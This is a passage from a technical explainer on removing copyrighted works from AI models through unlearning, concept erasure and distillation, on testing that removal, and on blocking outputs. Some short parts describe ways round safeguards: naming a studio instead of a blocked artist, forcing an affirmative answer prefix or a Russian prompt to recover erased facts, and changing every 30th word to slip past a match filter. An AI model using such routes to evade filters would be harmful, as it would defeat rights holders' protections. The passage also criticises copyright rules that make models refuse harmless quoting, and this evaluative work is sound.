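With β = 1, the factor starts at 1 because p and p_orig are initially equal. It falls to about 0.18 when the passage has become ten times less likely, and to about 0.002 when it is a thousand times less likely. The push therefore fades once the model has mostly stopped producing the text. As β approaches 0, the factor stays at 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent.

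Adding a retain term to this loss improved both forgetting and general performance, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while the forgetting term removes the particular facts. The model then gives fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) found preference-based methods generally more effective in its audits, because an altered answer doesn't reveal that something is missing. A novelist might object, since a chatbot that once summarised her plot correctly could now invent a different one and attribute it to her.

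### Erasing an artist's name from an image generator

Users often put an artist's name in a prompt to get that artist's style, so an artist can ask instead that the model stop associating the name with the style. Erased Stable Diffusion, which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes an image generator to remove that association.

The method trains a copy of the model to predict different noise whenever the prompt contains the name:

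target = ε(x, t) − s × [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

Here ε is the original model's noise prediction, x is the noisy picture, t indicates how much noise it contains, and c is the artist's name. The prediction ε(x, t) uses no prompt, so the part in square brackets is how much the name changes the prediction. The setting s controls the strength of the erasure. If s is 1 and the original model predicts 0.20 for one value in the picture without the name and 0.26 with it, the target is 0.14. The copy therefore learns to shift its prediction away from the style by 0.06, the same amount that the name shifted the original's prediction towards it.

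The developer needs only the name of the style or content to erase, because the original model generates the pictures used for retraining. To erase a style, the software changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture, which limits the effect on prompts that don't mention the artist. To erase content that should disappear however the user words the prompt, such as nudity, it changes the other layers instead.

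The method has no forget set, so it doesn't attempt to reproduce a model that never trained on the artist's pictures. Suppose an illustrator asks a company to remove twelve book covers. Erasing her name would make the model worse at imitating her on request, but one of the covers might be in the training data with a caption that gives only the book's title. If the model has memorised that cover, prompting it with the title could still produce a near-copy. A user could also get something close to her style by describing it without naming her.

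As with Spider-Man, even a model retrained without the twelve pictures could learn the illustrator's style from other pictures, including imitations with her name in the caption. Concept erasure would therefore do more for an illustrator who objects to imitations sold under her name. If she objects to copies of particular covers, she needs a method aimed at those pictures and their captions.

### The "Who's Harry Potter?" experiment

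The best-known attempt to remove particular books from a language model is *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). The two Microsoft researchers tried to make the chat version of Llama 2 7B behave as if it had never trained on J. K. Rowling's series.

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich found gradient ascent unpromising for removing the Harry Potter books from a model. The method raises the model's loss on the text it is meant to forget. If Harry introduces himself with "My name is", raising the loss on the next word mostly damages the model's grasp of ordinary introductions. If the text names Harry's best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" may make "Hermione" the most likely answer. Eldan and Russinovich wanted to give the model a plausible alternative for every token, the one that a model not trained on the books would have predicted.

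To produce these alternatives, they had GPT-4 list distinctive expressions in passages from the books and suggest ordinary replacements. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and "Jon" for "Harry". The original Llama model then predicted each next token in the translated text, which had fewer names that could prompt predictions based on the books.

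They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more inclined to continue any text as a Harry Potter story. Comparing the two models showed which tokens were specific to the books. The software calculated a new score for every possible next token:

v_generic = v_base − α × max(0, v_reinforced − v_base)

Here v_base is the original model's score for the token, v_reinforced is the score from the copy with extra training, and α was 5. Suppose "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 12 in the copy, while "her" scores 6 in both. The new score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, and "her" stays at 6, so "her" becomes the target. The max function leaves a token's score unchanged if the extra training did not raise it.

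Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered text of the books, with the new targets in place of the real next tokens. This taught the model to continue a passage full of Harry Potter names as it would an ordinary passage. The researchers also had to keep the dictionary from teaching the model that a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon. The training text contained 2.1 million tokens from the books and 1 million tokens of generated discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them.

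The last stage took about 150 steps. The paper's summary gives the computing time as about one GPU-hour, but its main text gives roughly 30 minutes on four GPUs, or two GPU-hours. Neither figure includes the work done by GPT-4. By comparison, Meta used more than 184,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the model.

The changed model named a talking cat and a dragon when asked for Harry Potter's two best friends. The probability that it would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to zero. Eldan and Russinovich also used GPT-4 to score how much familiarity with the books the model showed on 300 prompts, and the score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on general tests fell only slightly, for example from 0.577 to 0.557 on a test of everyday reasoning.

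The researchers reported some leaks. The model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, though it credited the school to another author, and it still completed a sentence with the insult "Mudblood". The researchers thought these leaks showed only the kind of knowledge found on Wikipedia. They also warned that their prompts might miss what a determined user could extract, and published the weights so others could try.

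### What later examiners found

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) looked for passages that the procedure had barely affected. The researchers cut the first four books into about 1,000 passages and found 188 with similar membership inference scores under the original and altered models. They gave the altered model the first 200 words of each of these passages and generated 20 continuations. GPT-4 rated about 5% of the continuations at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the original story. The rate for the books as a whole was probably lower, because the test used only the passages that seemed least affected. A continuation that tells a similar story also doesn't necessarily copy the text word for word.

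The altered model also answered some questions correctly but gave the wrong source. Its output described "Alohomora" as a spell that unlocks doors, but placed it in a series called "Magic for Good". The fine-tuning had apparently weakened the spell's link to the books more than its link to unlocking doors.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that the altered model's results depended heavily on the kind of test. On a familiarity measure like the one in the original study, it scored 77% lower than Llama 2, and it stayed lower under all their attempts to bring the knowledge back. But on trivia questions it did about as well as Llama 2, and slightly better when it had to write short answers. They argue that the familiarity measure favored the method, because a high score requires words specific to Harry Potter, which the fine-tuning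 taught the model to avoid.

The evidence on other languages is mixed. Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian and found that the altered model still showed less familiarity than Llama 2, although Llama 2 also did poorly in those languages. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in which Russian questions easily produced correct facts about Harry, Dumbledore and Snape. In English, the 2025 audit found that the altered model answered that Hogwarts had no headmaster, but named Dumbledore when the auditors forced it to begin with an affirmative answer.

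Lynch and colleagues also found that the altered model was less familiar with two subjects the procedure had not targeted, English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. Eldan and Russinovich had expected some damage to related knowledge and suggested repairing it with further training.

None of these tests included a Llama 2 model trained without the books, so nobody knows how closely the altered model resembled one. Such a model could still know who Dumbledore is, so the altered model's knowing this need not be a failure, but its denial that Hogwarts has a headmaster probably is. The experiment showed that a little fine-tuning can greatly change how a model continues a story, but the trivia results are strong evidence against the paper's claim to have "effectively" erased the model's ability to recall the books.

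The series was also an unusual test case because its invented names made the dictionary possible and GPT-4 already knew the books well. Eldan and Russinovich doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer unique terms and conveys ideas that remain when names are changed. A realistic novel with few distinctive names could pose a similar problem.

### Newer ways of subtracting a work

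*Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes many later variations on these methods. Some generate replacement text automatically, and others train a small set of additional weights on the forget set and then subtract those weights. Another approach, representation misdirection, changes the network's internal signals instead of its predictions. Training pushes the signals in certain layers towards a random direction when the model processes text from the forget set, and keeps them close to their original values for other text.

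Subtraction has also returned in a different form. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, first train a copy of the model to memorise the forget set even better, while keeping its predictions on the retain set the same. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

w_forget = w_orig + α × (w_orig − w_mem)

Here w_orig is a weight in the original model, w_mem is the same weight after the extra memorisation, and α sets how far to move the weight in the opposite direction. If memorising moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and α is 4, the new weight is 0.38.

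Unlike the log in the one-weight example, this calculation measures the text's effect on the finished model. It also avoids gradient ascent, because the training only lowers the loss. But it assumes that if a small move in one direction strengthens the memory, a larger move in the opposite direction will weaken it. Forgetting improved up to α = 4 and got worse at α = 8. The best version scored only 0.068 on a test of similarity to a retrained model, where a perfect match scores 1.

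### Distilling the altered model into a new one

A more thorough approach transfers the altered model's behaviour into new weights. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first suppress the unwanted material with an ordinary unlearning method, then use the resulting model as the teacher.

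One experiment shows why new weights may be necessary. Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same predictions as the English-only one, until the two agreed almost perfectly. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, so its weights had kept something that its outputs did not show. When the researchers trained a third model, with random starting weights, to imitate the English-only model, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

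Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

w_start = (1 − α) × w_suppressed + α × β × N

Here w_suppressed is a weight after ordinary unlearning, N is a random number, β sets the amount of noise, and α sets how much of the old weight to discard. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α made the removal harder to reverse but required more computation. At the strongest settings, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computation.

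If that ratio held for the 70-billion-weight model whose retraining would cost about $9 million, distillation would cost between $5.4 million and $7.2 million. A developer that still has its data would have little reason to accept a weaker guarantee for such a modest saving when removing a single novel. But many companies already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones. For them, applying unlearning to the large model before distilling it adds little cost, though distillation leaves the large model itself unchanged, which matters if the company keeps using it.

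Distillation also makes it less important to find every copy. The student learns from the teacher's predictions instead of the actual next tokens, so it can train on an undetected copy of *Sandman Slim* without necessarily learning the novel's words. In these experiments, the developers had to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. But distillation can remove only what no longer appears in the teacher's predictions, so the student will probably pick up any general skill that the teacher gained from the novel.

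The strongest results come from small models and broad targets, such as a whole language or all multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues also tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from a model with 2 billion weights. The model became harder to retrain in those subjects, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5% on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect that they used too little text, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much as the original pretraining used. They did not test removing a single book.

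### Which methods have a proof

Full retraining without the forget set is exact by construction. Cai and colleagues trace the formal deletion guarantees for approximate methods to linear and logistic models. Those methods combine a calculation much like the influence formula with random noise that hides the remaining error, which lets researchers prove limits on ε and δ in the formal definition. Zhang and colleagues note that these methods need the Hessian, which makes them impractical for large language models.

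Several methods for neural networks do come with theorems, but these concern other properties:

| Method | What the researchers proved | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based removal | The result is close to retraining, within stated ε and δ | Linear and logistic models |
| Negative preference optimisation | The weights drift away far more slowly than under gradient ascent | A simple logistic model |
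| Removing the shared part of the gradient | A small forgetting step has only a limited effect on the retain loss | Models with a smooth loss, under idealised conditions |
| Memorising, then extrapolating | The memorisation stage settles without collapse | Models that meet several assumptions about the loss |

Only the theorem in the first row proves a limit on how much influence the deleted data can still have. The other theorems are about keeping the model usable, and none proves that a novel's influence is gone. Erased Stable Diffusion, "Who's Harry Potter?" and distillation are supported by experiments rather than theorems.

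A developer could, in principle, apply the first kind of proof to the last layer of a language model, which works like a logistic model if all the other layers stay fixed. But the other layers were also trained on the novel, and the proof would not cover them.

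## Testing whether the work is gone

There is no proven limit on how much of a novel's influence remains in a large language model after a developer alters the trained weights to remove it, so a developer who says the novel is gone has to support the claim with tests. The tests need the original model, the altered model and a reference model trained without the novel, as well as comparable books that none of the three was trained on.

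### A protocol in seven steps

A tester could work through these steps in order, giving all three models the same tests:

1. Ask for continuations. The tester gives each model openings from throughout the novel and compares its output with the real text. Prompts should vary in length, since longer ones can bring out text that short ones miss.
2. Ask about the content. Some questions should be plain trivia, which the altered "Who's Harry Potter?" model could still answer.
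3. Rephrase and translate the questions. If the model accepts pictures, some questions should use a picture instead of a name.
4. Run membership inference, comparing the model's loss on the novel with its loss on similar unseen books.
5. Measure general ability, including knowledge of closely related works that the developer meant to keep.
6. Remove several more works, one request at a time, and repeat the tests after each. A small loss of ability may add up.
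7. Make the changes that a developer might ordinarily make later, such as compressing the model or fine-tuning it for another purpose, and test for the novel again.

### Why zero is the wrong target

A model that never trained on the novel would usually score above zero on continuations and questions, so zero is not the right target. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides a reference model to show how much higher the score should be. The researchers started with models of 7 billion weights that had not trained on the test material. They fine-tuned one copy on both the forget set and the retain set, and another, the reference model, on the retain set alone.

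In one test, the forget set was the Harry Potter books and the retain set was articles from a fan wiki about them. In the other, both sets were BBC news articles from after August 2023.

MUSE scores text with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in two texts, allowing gaps. Suppose the real passage has ten words, the model writes eight, and six of them match in order. The matching words are 75% of the model's text and 60% of the original. The score combines these percentages as 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67, which is 67 on MUSE's scale.

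The reference model, which never trained on the Harry Potter novels, scored 14.3 when continuing passages from them, because two pieces of English prose usually share some common words in the same order. It scored 28.9 on questions about the books, probably in part because the fan wiki covers the same characters. An altered model that scores 0 on those questions contains less information about Harry Potter than the reference model.

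Yoon and colleagues credit MUSE with comparing its privacy results to the reference, but object that it treats lower scores for text and knowledge as better, so a model can do well by refusing every question. An older benchmark, TOFU, compares the probabilities that the altered and retrained models give to right and wrong answers. Several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and counted missing answers instead.

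The same standard applies to mistakes and general ability. A reference model may invent a plot when someone asks about a novel it was not trained on, so an altered model that does the same has not failed. The developer may prefer a refusal, but that is a product decision. To check whether the altered model has lost any general skill it gained from the novel, Yoon and colleagues want tests on new tasks that the removed data might have helped with. For one novel among millions of texts, the difference would probably be too small to measure.

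### How forgetting too much gives the work away

MUSE's privacy measure uses the AUC from membership inference, but in the opposite direction from the tests described earlier. Here, AUC is the chance that a random passage from the forget set looks *less* familiar to the model than a random passage from similar text it never trained on. On the news articles, the original model's AUC was close to 0 because almost every article it had trained on looked more familiar than the unseen text. The reference's AUC was 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected when neither group looks more familiar.

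The measure compares the altered model with the reference:

privacy score = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) ÷ AUC of reference

If the unlearned model's AUC is 0.80 and the reference's is 0.50, the score is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or +60%. An AUC of 0.20 would give −60%, and the original model's AUC of nearly 0 gives about −100%. A negative score means the model has forgotten too little, and a positive score means it has forgotten too much. MUSE accepts scores between −5% and +5%. Using the reference's AUC as the baseline also accounts for ordinary differences between the two groups of text, such as newer slang in the unseen books.

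At +60%, a passage from the removed novel has a higher loss than an unseen passage in 80% of comparisons. A novel the model had never trained on would not stand out like this. Someone could test a list of novels, pick out those with abnormally high losses, and infer that the company had trained on them and later tried to remove them. The same kind of inference would be a serious problem for a patient whose medical records had been in the training data. A novelist might welcome the evidence, but it would also show that the model doesn't match the reference.

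### The state of the methods in 2024

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on both collections. The table gives some of the Harry Potter results. The best result in each column is the one closest to the reference model's.

| Model | Continuing the books | Questions about the books | Privacy score | Questions about the fan wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% | 66.9 |
| Reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
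| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | −25.0% | 0 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0 | 0 | −24.3% | 0 |
| The same, with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5% | 44.6 |
| Subtracting the weight changes from extra training | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5% | 64.7 |
| "Who's Harry Potter?" | 18.0 | 55.7 | +56.5% | 63.6 |

Gradient ascent and plain negative preference optimisation stopped the copying but ruined the model. Negative preference optimisation with a penalty came close to the reference on the first two tests, but the model lost much of its knowledge of the fan wiki and still showed signs of having been trained on the novels. Subtracting weights changed very little. The researchers' version of the "Who's Harry Potter?" method combined the predictions of two models during generation and left out the original experiment's final fine-tuning. It removed most of the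 wording but hardly any of the knowledge. The trivia results for the original method were similar.

No method reached the accepted privacy range for either collection. Gradient ascent came closest on the news articles, with +5.2%, but only because it had damaged the model so badly that removed articles could hardly be told apart from unseen ones. It scored zero on every other test.

The researchers also tested larger and repeated removals of news articles, using gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and their variants. As the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, the models performed worse on the material they were supposed to keep. Performance also tended to fall when the researchers split the larger set into four requests and handled them one after another. Each request was about as large as six novels, so the result is more worrying for a company with a steady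 flow of requests than for one removing a single book.

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoTaEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model stops producing text similar to a listed work but keeps the facts in it, since copyright doesn't protect facts. If a method makes the model forget who won an election reported in a removed article, its score rises on MUSE but falls on CoTaEval.

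Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on CNN articles and compared eight methods. Four of the methods altered the weights, and the others changed the model's instructions or how it generated text. The researchers used eight measures of similarity, from exact matches to closeness in meaning, and combined them into a win rate, the chance that a method does better than another randomly chosen method on the same example and measure.

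| Method | Win rate for reducing similarity | Facts from the listed articles | Facts from other articles | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.9 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 | 33.1 |
| Instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0 |

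With the most effective unlearning method, the model lost about 30% of its score on facts from the listed articles, and even more on facts from articles nobody had asked to remove. A written instruction did less damage and had a win rate nearly as high, but some long copied passages still appeared in the output. The win rate only ranks the methods against each other, so a win rate of 66.2% does not mean the method removed two thirds of the copied text.

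In both benchmarks, and in most later ones, the researchers taught the models the works by fine-tuning them just before the removal. A model usually learns a real novel during pretraining, along with reviews, quotations and pirated copies, and the developer may not find all of this material. However, Yu and colleagues found that models were generally slowest to unlearn the data they had trained on last, so the benchmarks may be harder in that respect. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method would remove a novel that a commercial model learned in pretraining.

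### Better scores on the same books

By 2026, newer methods did much better on MUSE's Harry Potter test. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, lowered the score of each real next token only until it was no longer clearly higher than the scores of the most likely alternatives. Training took about 65 seconds on one GPU and stopped once this was true at enough positions in a small sample of the forget set.

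The altered model scored 30.9 on questions about the books, almost the same as the reference's 30.3, and 65.3 on the fan wiki, compared with 68.7. It scored only 0.9 on continuations, while the reference scored about 14.5. This low score is excellent if the goal is to stop copying, but it also suggests that the model avoids the real text more than a model never trained on the books would. The main comparison omits the privacy score, which could show whether the novels are now unusually unfamiliar to the model.

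The method did worse on the BBC articles, where its score on the articles it was supposed to keep fell to 23.1, compared with 55.3 for the reference. This may be because the two sets of news articles are more alike than a novel and a wiki. Results also depend heavily on settings. Negative preference optimisation with the same kind of penalty scored 67.7 on the fan wiki in this study, but 44.6 in the original MUSE results.

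Di Gennaro and colleagues also proved a limit on exact copying. If the model gives the real next token a probability of at most ρ at k positions in a passage, the chance of reproducing the whole passage is at most:

ρ^k

This limit holds because the chance of the full passage is the product of the probabilities at each position, and the probabilities at the other positions can't exceed 1. For a 50-token passage with ρ = 0.5 and k = 45, the limit is 0.5^45, or about 3 in 100 trillion. The limit applies only when the prompt is the exact opening and the output is the exact continuation, so it doesn't cover paraphrases. A passage outside the small sample used for the stopping rule may also not meet the condition.

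In a separate test with invented biographies, larger models had memorised more before the removal, but the amount left afterwards was similar at every size. The larger models also kept more of their other abilities. This is encouraging for commercial models, although the largest model tested had only about 7 billion weights.

### Pictures and style

A model that answers questions about pictures can recognise a character without being told its name. In *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026) introduced CoVUBench to test for this. The benchmark has 2,420 questions about 20 invented characters and logos, shown in varied scenes and forms, such as a toy figure or a print on a T-shirt. Some questions name the character, while others show a picture and ask about the character in it.

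Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned two models on this material and tested five methods for unlearning 5% of it. In the larger model, which had 7 billion weights, gradient ascent removed about 82% of the keywords expected in correct answers, but the model's answers about the remaining characters became much less like the correct ones. A method that trained the model to prefer refusals preserved those answers better but removed only about 11% of the keywords. When they tried to remove 20% of the material, gradient ascent and two other methods removed all of it but also eliminated all useful answers about the rest.

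Gradient ascent was also noticeably less effective when a question used a picture. An illustrator who tests a model only by typing her character's name could therefore miss information that a drawing would reveal. The published results don't include a model retrained without the characters, but because the characters are invented, such a model would presumably contain very little information about them.

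*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) argues that infringement under EU copyright law can involve narrative voice, characters and plot structure as well as matching words. Its framework, PSALM, uses an AI model as the judge. Six of its evaluators compare style and content, and four assess whether parody, pastiche, quotation or stock elements of a genre might excuse or explain a resemblance.

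Researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on passages from Dutch literature published before 1900, in English and modern Dutch translations, and then used negative preference optimisation to remove some authors and books. Exact matches with the removed passages fell from nearly 100% to zero. On a scale where 1 means nearly identical, scores for writing style and narrative voice fell from almost 1 to between about 0.25 and 0.35. Before any fine-tuning, the average style score had been 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch.

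Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that unlearning left some of the authors' style behind. Their comparison with the model before fine-tuning doesn't establish this. The right reference would be a model trained on the retained passages, which include other books by some of the same authors, and it might have picked up a similar style from them. Some of the remaining similarity may also have come from the prompts, because the model before fine-tuning received general scenarios, while the altered model received the training questions, which could mention characters and events from the passages.

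The AI judge mostly gave the expected scores on 50 text pairs written to test it, but Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement. The framework is more useful for finding outputs that a lawyer should read than for deciding whether a novel's influence is gone.

### When compression brings the text back

Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights, called quantisation, to reduce the memory and computation it needs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantisation can undo unlearning. Models altered with unlearning methods designed to protect their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Rounding their weights to 4 bits raised the figure to 83%.

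In one of the Harry Potter results, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set reduced the continuation score from 99.8 to 13.0, but 4-bit rounding raised it to 75.6. The same rounding barely changed the reference model's score, from 14.3 to 13.6. Rounding the unlearned model to 8 bits instead barely raised its score.

The cause is the size of the rounding step, which in the simplest method is:

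step = largest weight in the group ÷ 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits, and the largest weight is taken as an absolute value. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8, and unlearning moves another weight from 0.32 to 0.33. With 4 bits the step is 0.1, so both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, so they round to about 0.319 and 0.331 and the change remains.

Unlearning methods usually make small changes because large ones damage the model. Zhang and colleagues note that the MUSE experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001, while Llama 3 8B was trained with a rate of up to 0.0003. When they made larger changes to selected parts of the model, much less text returned after rounding. In one Harry Potter test, the larger changes lowered the continuation score after rounding from 66.0 to 0, but also lowered the score on retained material from 53.2 to 43.2.

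Later work suggests that this weakness depends on the method. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also found that small weight changes often disappear with 4-bit rounding and mostly survive with 8-bit rounding. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates larger changes in a few layers, so that more weights round to a different value. *KUDA* (2026), which alters a model's internal signals, reports that the removed knowledge did not consistently return with either kind of rounding, though its 4-bit models lost some general ability.

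A work's continued absence from a model's output after compression doesn't prove that the work is gone. Plain gradient ascent passes this test too, because the ruined model has nothing useful left to recover. Compression can also make the removal look more complete than it is. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) examined 150 altered models with 20 measures, and some measures of text reproduction fell in many models after 4-bit rounding. A tester should therefore compress the reference model the same way before comparing the two.

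### When further training brings it back

A little further training can also revive removed material, as Yoon and colleagues point out. In the biology experiment described earlier, a model altered to hide the subject needed about a seventh as much further training to reach a normal level as a model trained on strictly filtered data.

These results suggest that much of the information stayed in the weights and that unlearning mainly changed whether the model used it. Compression provides especially strong evidence because simple rounding uses no text, so if a passage returns, the altered weights must still have contained what was needed to reproduce it.

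Further training is harder to interpret. If the new training data includes the novel, any model can learn it, even one that never saw it before. It is more useful to compare how quickly the altered model and the reference learn it under identical training. If fine-tuning on unrelated text brings the novel back in the altered model but doesn't produce it in the reference, that is much stronger evidence that the altered model still contained it. The biology result concerned a whole subject in a small model, so the sevenfold difference may not apply to a novel in a large one.

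### When users cannot reach the weights

If a company keeps its model's weights private, users can't round them or train them further. This addresses the concern of a novelist who worries only that strangers will use those techniques to recover her text from a chatbot. It no longer does so once the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then change their own copy.

Even if the weights are private, the company itself may compress the model to make it cheaper to run, or fine-tune it for a new version. A test of the uncompressed model is weak evidence about the compressed one that customers use. If the company offers a fine-tuning service, customers can also change the model's behaviour without seeing the weights. The company would need to repeat its tests after each of these changes and control what customers can train.

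Users may be able to recover traces of a removed work without changing the weights, as an audit did when it got the altered "Who's Harry Potter?" model to produce Dumbledore's name. Keeping the weights private also doesn't address a novelist's complaint that their work was used without consent.

### What an outside auditor would need to see

An auditor who can only use the chatbot can show that removal failed, for example by getting the chatbot to produce a long passage from the work that the reference model would be very unlikely to write. But the auditor cannot confirm that removal succeeded, because a refusal may come from the weights, the chatbot's instructions or a separate filter. To tell these apart, the auditor needs to test the model with the filters and instructions switched off, and then test the product as customers use it.

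The most important item is a reference model, along with a record of how the company made it. If full retraining is too expensive, the company could use an earlier checkpoint or, as Yoon and colleagues also suggest, run a smaller retraining experiment. If the work was added during fine-tuning, the company could repeat only that stage without the work. The company should state the limits of any substitute it uses. An early checkpoint also lacks everything else the model learned afterwards, and a small model may memorise much less than a large one.

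The auditor also needs the exact forget set, the search methods used to find it, and the list of doubtful matches the company kept, because a missed copy would influence the reference too. No one can prove from the final weights which procedure produced them, so the auditor needs the training and unlearning code, the logs, and enough access to repeat some of the steps.

For membership inference, the auditor needs the probability that the model assigns to each token, and comparable books that were not in its training data. To test the effects of compression and further training, the auditor needs a copy of the weights, but could work with it on the company's computers. The auditor should choose the test passages and questions independently and keep them secret until the company has finished altering the model. Otherwise the company could train the model to pass those particular tests.

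## Blocking outputs instead

A company can also leave the novel's influence in the weights and control what its product shows. A chatbot or image generator usually includes other software that checks the user's request before it reaches the model and the result before the user sees it. This kind of output suppression is attractive mainly because adding a title to a blocklist requires no training.

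### Checking the request

The simplest check looks for a name in the prompt. In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, the successor to its DALL·E models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes how the generator refuses requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. The company said it was taking this conservative approach while it learned how creative people used the tool.

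A name check needs little storage because the developer keeps no pictures, only a list of artists' names. A language model that can already identify the artists can replace the list. But a user can misspell the name, describe the style without it, or upload one of the artist's pictures and ask for something similar. A rule that covers only living artists also doesn't help the heirs of one who died last year, although her copyright probably has decades left to run. A name check can wrongly refuse an illustrator who wants a draft in her own style, or anyone who wants a parody.

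The Decoder reported that OpenAI blocked artists' names but allowed the styles of studios, and that users made large numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Users who were blocked from naming the director Hayao Miyazaki could often get much the same picture by naming his studio, though ChatGPT sometimes refused those requests too.

OpenAI measured how often its safeguards failed and how often they refused acceptable requests, across all its image policies, not just the one on artists. On prompts based on outside testers' attempts to get round the rules, the filters alone let through 4.5% of violations and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the rates were 2.9% and 14.4%. On prompts that reflected real-world use, the extra refusals changed each rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

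It is unclear whether the rule on living artists still applies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, describes checks on prompts, uploaded pictures and finished images, but does not mention artists' styles or copyright.

### Telling the model to decline

A request that passes these checks reaches the model together with a system prompt, which is text the developer places at the start of every conversation. Willison (2026) compared two versions of Anthropic's system prompt for its Claude models in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. The version for Claude Fable 5.1 forbids reproducing lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part, except for lyrics and poems first published before 1929. Once Claude has declined, it must keep declining reworded requests for the rest of the conversation and offer to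 describe or analyse the work instead.

This method needs no reference copy, but it works only if the model recognises the work. In one of Anthropic's examples, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog running very fast. Claude is supposed to recognise the video game character Sonic from the description and offer a different design. It might fail to recognise a page from an obscure novel, though it could probably recite little of that novel anyway.

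The instruction blocks many harmless requests. A critic can't get Claude to quote one line of a recent song, and Claude may treat a songwriter's own lyrics as someone else's when she pastes them in line by line. The instruction also blocks parodies of characters, because Anthropic tells Claude that a new pose, style or scene does not make a known character original.

The instruction also has limited reach because, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude. Models do not always follow such an instruction either, and in the CoTaEval tests they still copied passages.

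Developers therefore also fine-tune models to refuse requests for protected text. They need examples of requests and good refusals to do this, but not a copy of every protected book. The model may still comply with a request phrased in an unfamiliar way, and a model trained to be cautious may refuse to recite a poem that is long out of copyright.

### Blocking a long match

Other methods compare the model's output with a list of protected texts. In match-blocking decoding, the software checks each word before adding it to the answer. If the word would complete a run of, say, 50 words from a listed text, the software sets that word's probability to zero, and the model generates a different one.

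The developer needs a copy of each work to build the list. After that, it can store just a hash of every 50-word run instead of the text, which for a 100,000-word novel means 99,951 hashes. Nobody can read the novel from the hashes, but the developer needs the text again to change the run length.

Alternatively, the software can compare the finished answer with the reference file. The table shows how a filter that blocks any 50-word match would treat four answers, and what would change if the limit were 30 words.

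| Answer | Longest run shared with the work | 50-word limit | 30-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete lyric of 40 words | 40 words | Shown | Blocked |
| A complete novel with every 40th word changed | 39 words | Shown | Blocked |
| A review that quotes 60 words of the novel | 60 words | Blocked | Blocked |
| An essay that quotes 35 words of the novel | 35 words | Shown | Blocked |

With the 50-word limit, the filter blocks the review but allows both complete copies, the lyric and the altered novel. The lyric is shorter than 50 words. The altered novel is 97.5% identical to the original, but every 40th word is changed, so no matching run is longer than 39 words. Lowering the limit to 30 blocks both copies, but it also blocks the essay, and someone could still evade the filter by changing every 30th word.

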